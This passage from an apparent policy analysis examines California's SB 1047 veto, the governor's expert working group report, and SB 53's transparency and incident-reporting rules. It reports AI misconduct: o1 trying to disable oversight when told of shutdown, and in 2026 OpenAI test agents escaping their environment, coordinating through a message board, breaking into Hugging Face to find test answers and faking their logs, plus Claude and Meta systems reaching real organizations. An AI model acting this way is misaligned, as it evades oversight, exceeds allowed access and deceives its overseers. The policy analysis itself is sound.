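The size and timing of the recovery depended partly on events that nobody had arranged. Public support alone had not been enough in 2024. Wiener says that polls, including one that supporters and opponents ran together, put support for SB 1047 near 80 percent, though his other interviewer, Kevin Frazier, doubted that polls about AI mean much. Wiener also concedes that voters cared less about AI than about housing or healthcare. That changed partly because of the incidents of 2026, which were bad enough to frighten lawmakers but fell short of the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant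 to prevent. The first serious incident could have been much worse, or there could have been none for several more years, while the super PACs raised money and Congress tried again to preempt the states.

Preemption was just as hard to predict. Few people would have expected the Senate to vote 99 to 1 against the moratorium when its majority party mostly wanted lighter regulation, and a narrower moratorium might have passed.

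Even Wiener, who had followed the issue closely, did not expect Newsom to change his position. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. Seven months later Newsom, still in office, was asking for independent checks.

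## The evidence report the governor commissioned

In September 2024, Newsom could count on a later expert report because his office had just commissioned one, asking for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the working group that wrote the report, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had criticized SB 1047 in print that summer, but the reviewers of the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both written to Newsom in support of the bill.

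The assignment soon became vaguer. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), published that December, described the three leaders' task as helping to assess AI capabilities and "potential trajectories", and promised a review of recent research. Six months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explained its origins without mentioning a trajectory analysis. It stated that Newsom had asked for help developing an effective approach to generative AI, including suitable guardrails.

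Newsom's press office left out the word "trajectory" when it described the final report in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), as it had when it described the draft. Both releases still used the full phrase for what Newsom had requested.

### From draft to final report

The working group published its draft on March 18, 2025. It ran to 41 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). Readers disagreed about whether the draft supported waiting. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs an advocacy group on technology and democracy, told CalMatters that it mainly urged California to wait and see. TCAI, a group that campaigns for AI transparency, praised it in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* for making a persuasive case for acting now. Stein had a point, because the working group took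 no position on any bill and gave lawmakers principles instead of statutory language. But it also warned them that if they waited, they might not be able to legislate as well.

More than 60 people and organizations sent comments, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final report came out on June 17. The working group had added several paragraphs of new evidence about AI risks, more on conflicts between state and federal law, and a stronger critique of thresholds based only on computation.

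The group also made a small edit that changed its tone on extreme risks. The draft, which Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes at length, considered what would follow if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" were right. The final version changed this phrase to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks", though the group still said it was uncertain whether these people were right.

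### What counted as evidence

Because the science of testing AI is immature, the working group accepted historical comparisons, simulations, adversarial tests and reasoned prediction as evidence, in addition to records of harm. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. This directly challenges critics of SB 1047 who called the risks it addressed hypothetical, although predictions about AI lack the well-tested physics that supports predictions about nuclear weapons.

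The group's account of the technology relied mainly on the 2025 edition of the international assessment that Bengio chairs. The computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and training data about two and a half times. Experts disagreed over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the group saw partial evidence for all three views. It also listed tasks that models could not yet do, such as programming projects lasting several days. Parts of that list were soon out of date, because by late 2026 AI agents were often completing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

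Most of the group's evidence from after the veto came from the developers. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In April, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Some evidence also came from outside researchers, who had designed a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists.

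The group also cited experiments in which models deceived the people testing them. When researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time. The group thought such cases probably showed no immediate risk but might foreshadow one.

The report advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 1047 had already partly done this through its exception for readily available information.

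### The historical cases

The group's main example on timing was the internet. Its designers built the early network for a small community of trusted users, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day, and he could not stop it. The government prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial, and by then they were much harder to fix.

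The other two long cases concern companies that knew more than the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs, and weaker federal regulation preempted tougher state measures. Oil companies modeled global warming fairly accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s but publicly treated it as doubtful. The group used the cases to argue for disclosure and outside checks, and did not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

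It added three short examples of rules that worked without ruining an industry: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts.

None of these six cases involves a law that came too early and did lasting damage, so they cannot test Newsom's worry, or Li's, that a badly designed early rule might hold back a useful technology. The group's figures for the cost of delay are also rough. It cited an estimate that cybercrime costs between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of American GDP each year, but it did not estimate how much of that loss earlier security rules would have prevented.

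### "Trust but verify"

The working group called its general approach "trust, but verify", meaning that the state would draw on developers' knowledge of their own models but have outsiders check their claims. The group's advice overlapped a good deal with SB 1047.

| Subject | The working group's advice | Nearest part of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public disclosure about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release | Redacted safety protocols and audit reports |
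| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | Annual audit by an auditor the developer hires |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and weigh covering people who are not employees | Protection for employees and contractors who report violations or unreasonable risks |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Mandatory for developers, within 72 hours, for four kinds of incident |
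| Thresholds | Computation as a first filter at most, with a way to replace the measure itself | Computation and cost together; the state could adjust only the computation figures |

The group based its argument for transparency on how little companies disclosed. On an index that academic researchers compiled in 2024, major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. The group thought companies could disclose much more with little harm to security or trade secrets, partly because they already produce most of the information for internal use. This is plausible for a summary of safety tests, but the group did not estimate the harm.

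Disclosure can't reveal what a developer doesn't know, so the group also wanted assessments by people with no commercial ties to the developer. Many companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, and researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. The group favored a legal safe harbor for them like the one that protects people who look for computer security flaws. Developers would have paid their own auditors under SB 1047, so the group wanted more independence than the bill required.

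The group described incident reporting as relatively cheap, since a company pays only when something goes wrong. It also cited an estimate that a federal system for reporting cyberattacks would cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, although it thought the benefits probably far exceeded that. It wanted to start with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports would not distract from the important ones.

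Commenters on the draft disagreed about thresholds. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, called training computation "an excellent initial filter" and suggested combining it with tests of capability. The working group's final position was similar but less enthusiastic, and it noted that nobody had settled which capability tests were trustworthy enough to use. It also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. But it accepted exemptions based on revenue or head count if they are meant to protect startups, which is the stated purpose of SB 53's revenue test.

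### How long the chance would last

The working group wrote that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance "may not remain open indefinitely". It added that if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, the "stakes and costs for inaction" are "extremely high".

This warning includes no date. The group came closest to giving one when it compared AI with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and American law required belts in new cars nine years later, from 1968. The group thought society had "just a fraction of the time" for AI, but did not specify the fraction. Some of the experts it drew on thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

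The group's reason for hurrying was close to Collingridge's: early technical choices are hard to reverse once other systems depend on them. That supports building security into AI agents before businesses connect them to other systems, but it is a weaker reason to rush annual audits.

### Whether it was a trajectory analysis

To guide a law, a trajectory analysis would need to measure the same capability at several dates, project from those measurements, and indicate how uncertain the projection is. It would also need to explain why the projection calls for a particular rule.

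The working group described a good example of a forecast supporting climate policy. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that failing to address climate change could cost 5 to 20 percent of GDP a year, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. A government could disagree with those numbers and still see how they supported the policy. The group recommended learning from this approach but made no comparable estimate for AI.

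Part of such an analysis appeared in the same week as the group's draft. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete and found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would have more than doubled between the veto and the final report. METR projected that, if the trend continued, agents would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Transformer also reported the main objections. The tasks mostly involved software and were tidier than real work, and Miles Brundage, who had reviewed the working group's draft, thought the result applied to coding rather than to AI progress in general. The working group did not cite METR's study in its final report.

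The group's evidence was much less systematic. The growth rates for computation and data measure what goes into a model, not what it can do. The developers' reports show capabilities changing over a few months, but each company used its own tests and risk levels.

The group made no projection of its own but cited some short-term forecasts by developers. Anthropic's was one of the few that readers could check by June. In February the company thought its next model might need stronger safeguards, and in May it decided to add them. The successful forecast is useful, but it concerned the company's own decision.

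Even the growth rates could have supported a simple projection. If training computation grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that matched the largest training runs in mid-2025 would be only a tenth the size of the largest runs by early 2027. Lawmakers who wanted to cover only the few largest models could have used this to decide how often to raise the threshold. The group told them to update thresholds but did not suggest how quickly.

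The report is strongest where it links evidence to rules, and that link does not depend on a forecast. Since capabilities might advance slowly or very quickly, the group favored measures that would be useful either way, above all those that produce more evidence. This is a sensible way to make policy under uncertainty. It also implies that California could adopt disclosure rules without a trajectory analysis, which weakens one of the governor's reasons for the veto, that no such analysis existed.

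### What the findings implied about the veto

The working group agreed with Newsom that computation is a poor measure of risk on its own and that rules must adapt as the technology changes. Its summary of public comments also gave some support to the view that SB 1047's audits were premature, because several commenters described the market for outside evaluation as immature, with too few standards.

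The group was closer to the bill's supporters on the value of acting before harm occurs. It accepted prediction as evidence, and most of the measures it favored had some counterpart in SB 1047. Transformer wrote that the package "sounds an awful lot like the vetoed SB 1047".

The group did not assess the bill's strongest provisions, which were the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the penalties. A reader could accept all the group's findings and still think Newsom was right to reject those provisions. The findings are much harder to reconcile with rejecting the transparency, whistleblower and incident-reporting provisions for lack of evidence.

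### What was new since September 2024

Nearly all the material behind the group's policy advice was available before the veto. The Morris worm, the tobacco settlement and the Stern Review were all many years old. Researchers had called for a safe harbor in March 2024, and a federal advisory committee had recommended AI incident reporting in 2023.

The figures on corporate secrecy also predated the veto. In its comments on the draft, the digital rights group CDT (2025) cites two editions of the transparency index, in which developers met an average of 37 of 100 criteria in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The working group quoted the later edition's low scores for particular subjects but left out the overall improvement. Some of the rise may reflect a change in method, since the 2024 edition used reports that developers submitted. Still, the index measured the same thing at both dates, and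 the rise slightly weakens the case that only a law would make companies disclose more.

Most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities came after September 2024, including the virology result, the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of the experiments on deception. It made the risks that SB 1047 addressed look less hypothetical. But developers and researchers published it without waiting for the working group, and they would probably have published it even if Newsom had signed the bill.

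The commission's clearest contribution was getting people who had fought over SB 1047 to agree on a list of measures. Wiener called the draft "brilliant", according to Transformer, and Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, thought it was solid apart from its treatment of computation thresholds. That agreement was valuable to Wiener, who told CalMatters that he was considering which recommendations to add to SB 53.

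## How SB 53 answered the veto

Wiener rewrote SB 53 on July 8, 2025, three weeks after the working group's final report. The Senate had already passed a much narrower version 37 to 0. The new version, formally renamed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, borrowed heavily from the report. It fully addressed Newsom's complaint about thin evidence, partly addressed his complaint about rigidity, and barely addressed his complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI.

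### Rules that produce evidence

SB 53 responds to the lack of evidence by requiring developers to supply some. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

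The Act does not set a standard for any of these. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

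- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The dollar figure is twice the one in SB 1047. The definition also seems to leave out a case that SB 1047 covered, in which a human hacker attacks critical infrastructure using a model's precise instructions.

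Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. A smaller company's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, because unreleased models can be dangerous too. SB 1047 required no such regular summary. The committee's analysis links the requirement to the working group's warning that capable models might learn to get around oversight, which makes it one of the clearest cases where the group's report improved the law.

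SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

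*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes these requirements as "evidence-generating transparency measures". They are a reasonable reply to a governor who thought the state knew too little. But a trajectory analysis needs comparable measurements over time, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and danger levels. The Legislature states in its findings that "standardized, and objective reporting" is required, but the sections that follow set no common format for test results.

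The state also has difficulty checking what it receives. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security if it explains the redaction and keeps the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full version, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 gives the state no such authority. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion.

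The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 more favorably, as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53's text is closer to ARI's account. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and protects some whistleblowers, but it does not provide for inspections or audits.

### Whether yearly advice keeps pace

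The Act's main answer to rigidity is an annual review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend changes to the Legislature. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) calls this a feedback loop that lets the law adapt promptly. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists the review under "Responsiveness" and describes the department as recommending updates to "the law".

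The Act assigns the department only three definitions to review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could propose replacing the computation threshold with a test of capability, which would be a big change. But its review does not cover what counts as an incident, what a framework must contain, or how large the fines should be.

The process is also slow. If the Legislature adopted the department's first recommendations in an ordinary bill in 2027, they would take effect on January 1, 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, the rate the working group cited, the largest training runs would by then use more than 20 times as much computation as when he signed. Lawmakers could act faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, or by not waiting for the department's advice,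 but they could already do both before SB 53.

The scope of SB 53, which Newsom signed, is harder to adjust than that of SB 1047, which he vetoed. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's scope late in the process. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), dated September 12, still quotes Wiener's office praising that power, a week after the Assembly removed it.

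The Act gives a state agency only one power to make rules for frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if it is about as strict or stricter. The office can't update California's own reporting rules.

Company frameworks can change much faster. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Developers can therefore improve their safety practices without a new statute. They can also drop inconvenient promises, because the Act penalizes a developer for breaking its current framework but not for weakening it. Under SB 1047, a company that weakened its protocol would still have owed a duty of reasonable care.

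Leaving the law's scope to elected lawmakers has some merit, and companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them. The Act directs the department to favor definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training. But Newsom had demanded a framework that keeps pace with the technology, and an annual report to the Legislature does not achieve that by itself. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) was still arguing in August for a definition that adapts more readily. That November, Newsom said the state was strengthening its framework "to move as quickly as technology evolves" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

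### Targets and penalties

SB 53 kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticized and added a revenue test. It contains no special rules for high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, which he had said SB 1047 failed to take into account.

Newsom had also wanted consequences to be clear and enforceable. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. No harm has to occur first, and in that respect SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047, whose largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. It should also be easier to prove that a company broke a published promise than that it failed to take reasonable care.

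SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that took $1.3 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $130 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that could face it. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

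The San Francisco Public Press divides the maximum fine by 50 deaths and arrives at $20,000 per life. That figure is a little misleading, because the fine is for breaking the Act's rules, not for the deaths. Families could still sue under ordinary law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### What survived from SB 1047

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish with redactions; full copy to the attorney general on request | Write, follow and publish with redactions; no state right to the full copy | Kept, with less state access |
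| CalCompute | Planning consortium, if funded | Planning consortium, if funded | Kept |
| Anonymous internal reporting | All covered developers | Large developers only | Mostly kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Weakened |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; evidence of increased risk was enough | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; usually only after harm | Weakened |
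| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent; harm or imminent threat needed | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed | Smaller, but available earlier |
| Updating thresholds | Binding regulations on computation | Advice to the Legislature | Weakened |
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; framework describes any use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
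| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | Dropped |
| Reasonable care and the bar on unreasonably risky release | Both required | Neither | Dropped |
| State lawsuits for damages and injunctions | Attorney general | Penalties only | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Customer checks at large computing clusters | Required | None | Dropped |

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a change that is easy to miss. The Act uses its catastrophic risk standard mainly to define what companies must disclose and plan for, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the standard as creating a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The Act mentions care only in an unenforceable legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care".

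Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had called SB 1047's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. It also says that SB 53 dropped the pre-training duties and focused on release. A developer therefore has fewer obligations while building a model.

### The September amendments

The July version of SB 53 was tougher than the final one. According to the committee's analysis, it would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Before the floor votes, lawmakers removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. They also strengthened the bill in one place, lowering the casualty threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

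Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had proposed particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his staff said they could not answer.

The September 5 amendment changed incident reporting most. The July version would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to a safety risk. The final text requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already occurred. An incident that has harmed no one is reportable only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed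 to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a criminal group could steal the weights of a frontier model and the developer would have no duty to report it until somebody was injured. The agent incidents of 2026 soon exposed this gap. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks, told the newspaper that the theft of a model's weights should be "a huge, huge red flag", because it makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition, but its reasons apply to minor faults, not to the theft of a frontier model.

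Whistleblower protection became narrower in the same week. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees, while the final version covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". (The amendments removed contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary includes them.) Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that if more employees were protected, some would use the law unfairly against them. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, was disappointed with the result.

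The Act protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated it, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Neither ground requires anyone to have been hurt, so a later article in the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in saying that employees receive no protection before harm occurs. Rosenberg made a stronger objection when she said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem could cause damage on that scale. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report legal violations, but not to report a worrying practice that breaks no law.

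### Who supported it

The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 53 received 11 more votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate. Registered opposition fell from 165 companies and organizations against SB 1047, as counted by the San Francisco Public Press, to the eight business associations listed in the Senate's final analysis of SB 53.

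Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8. It argued that developers might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that a legal duty would hold them all to practices that several already followed. It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in the previous year's effort. It had judged SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when it thought the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Anthropic also wanted more detail about developers' tests and a way for regulators to update the rules. The Assembly had removed the attorney general's power to do so from the bill three days earlier.

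In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for delaying construction. The letter did not name SB 53. The final Act gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted, the federal option for incident reports. A year later, after its own security incidents, the company asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

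Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to Tran, and launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation. Tran also lists Google among the bill's opponents, although the San Francisco Public Press found that the company had taken no public position. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an opponent of SB 1047, praised SB 53 as more balanced, but the firm's head of government affairs, quoted by Industry Insider — California, called the precedent of state leadership the bill's "biggest danger".

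Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill and repeated Newsom's objection from 2024. An earlier draft had used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the group argued would catch harmless systems and miss smaller dangerous ones. It wanted a test based on capabilities and uses. Newsom signed the final bill although it did not adopt such a test.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) did not mention SB 1047, the veto, or a trajectory analysis. Newsom wrote that the experts' report had given the state a roadmap for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively". Much of the message concerned the federal government. He presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others and asked the Legislature to align it with any federal standards at least as protective. According to ARI, he said elsewhere that the bill "does a little, not enough".

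### The first year, and two other states

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, less than two weeks before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Outsiders have had little information beyond what the companies themselves publish. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary is not due until 2027.

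Assessments of the first year therefore concern the law's design more than its results. *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says California must strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Several contributors had a stake in the subject. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Neither report argues for returning to voluntary promises.

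New York's Legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", though some differences remain.

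Illinois went further than California. The law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

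### A better law or a later one

Newsom's defenders can argue that the veto led to a better-founded law that could last. SB 53 drew on an expert report and had far fewer opponents, and some of SB 1047's critics praised it. It added reports on internal use and a ban on false statements. Two large states then passed similar laws. SB 1047 might have had less influence elsewhere if companies had spent 2025 fighting it.

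The less flattering account is that California got the same core duty a year late and with fewer safeguards. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan from January 1, 2025. SB 53 required this from January 1, 2026, but without SB 1047's audits, duty of care or bar on dangerous releases. The Legislature passed both bills, but Newsom signed only SB 53.

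The way lawmakers narrowed SB 53 counts against the first account. If the experts' evidence had shown that SB 1047 required too much, the cuts should have followed their advice. Some did, such as the less prescriptive approach to safety plans. But the working group favored independent evaluation and suggested considering whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and lawmakers removed both from SB 53 more than two months after the group's report. Those cuts look like concessions made to reach an agreement with companies and the governor's office.

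New York and Illinois offer evidence for both sides. In New York, California's compromise became a reason to weaken a stronger bill. Twenty-one months after Newsom's veto, Illinois used the compromise as a base and added the audits that California had twice dropped. That makes it harder to argue that SB 1047's audits were wrong in principle, but it doesn't show whether auditors would have been ready in January 2026.

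## Whether SB 1047 would have covered the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this, but they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. California officials say SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, while Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered it.

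He is probably right if he means that OpenAI would have had to tell the state. The bill's audits are unlikely to have found the weakness beforehand, and it is even harder to show that the bill would have prevented the breach.

### From the first signs to the disclosures

The behavior emerged in May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, which draws on the company's technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board as they moved through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

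*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Politico's figure of 17,600 hacking actions by the agents from July 9 to July 13. The agents ran on two models, one already public and one unreleased, and OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions for the test. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents reached its own customers' data or had broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

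OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on July 21. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models reached those systems without escaping from anything, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The organizations' names also closely resembled those in the test. Meta later disclosed that its systems had also gained unauthorized access to another organization's.

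All of these disclosures were voluntary. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed, so the public learned of it from journalists about four months after it happened.

### The August 10 hearing

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He acknowledged that the state's information came from "voluntary public disclosure", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's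 reporting portal had received anything. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't mention any reports.

Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She slightly overstated one of them, describing loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires only a single death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injury from the Hugging Face breach, so it did not meet the lower threshold either.

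Snow did not say which of the law's conditions the incident had failed to meet. It clearly failed most of them, but whether it met the one about deception is less clear. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of the findings. The law makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

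The state could still have decided that the deception did not show enough added risk. The investigators published their findings about two weeks after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the logs. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach was exempt. The committee's background paper omits the deception category from its summary of the law.

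### Whether OpenAI would have had to report it

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 defined a safety incident much more broadly, mainly because a near miss could count as one.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | Behavior "other than at the request of a user" that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
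| Failed controls | A "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls that demonstrably increases that risk | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, with materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Incidents during tests | No exemption from reporting | Exemption for deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| Deadline | 72 hours after learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in it | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
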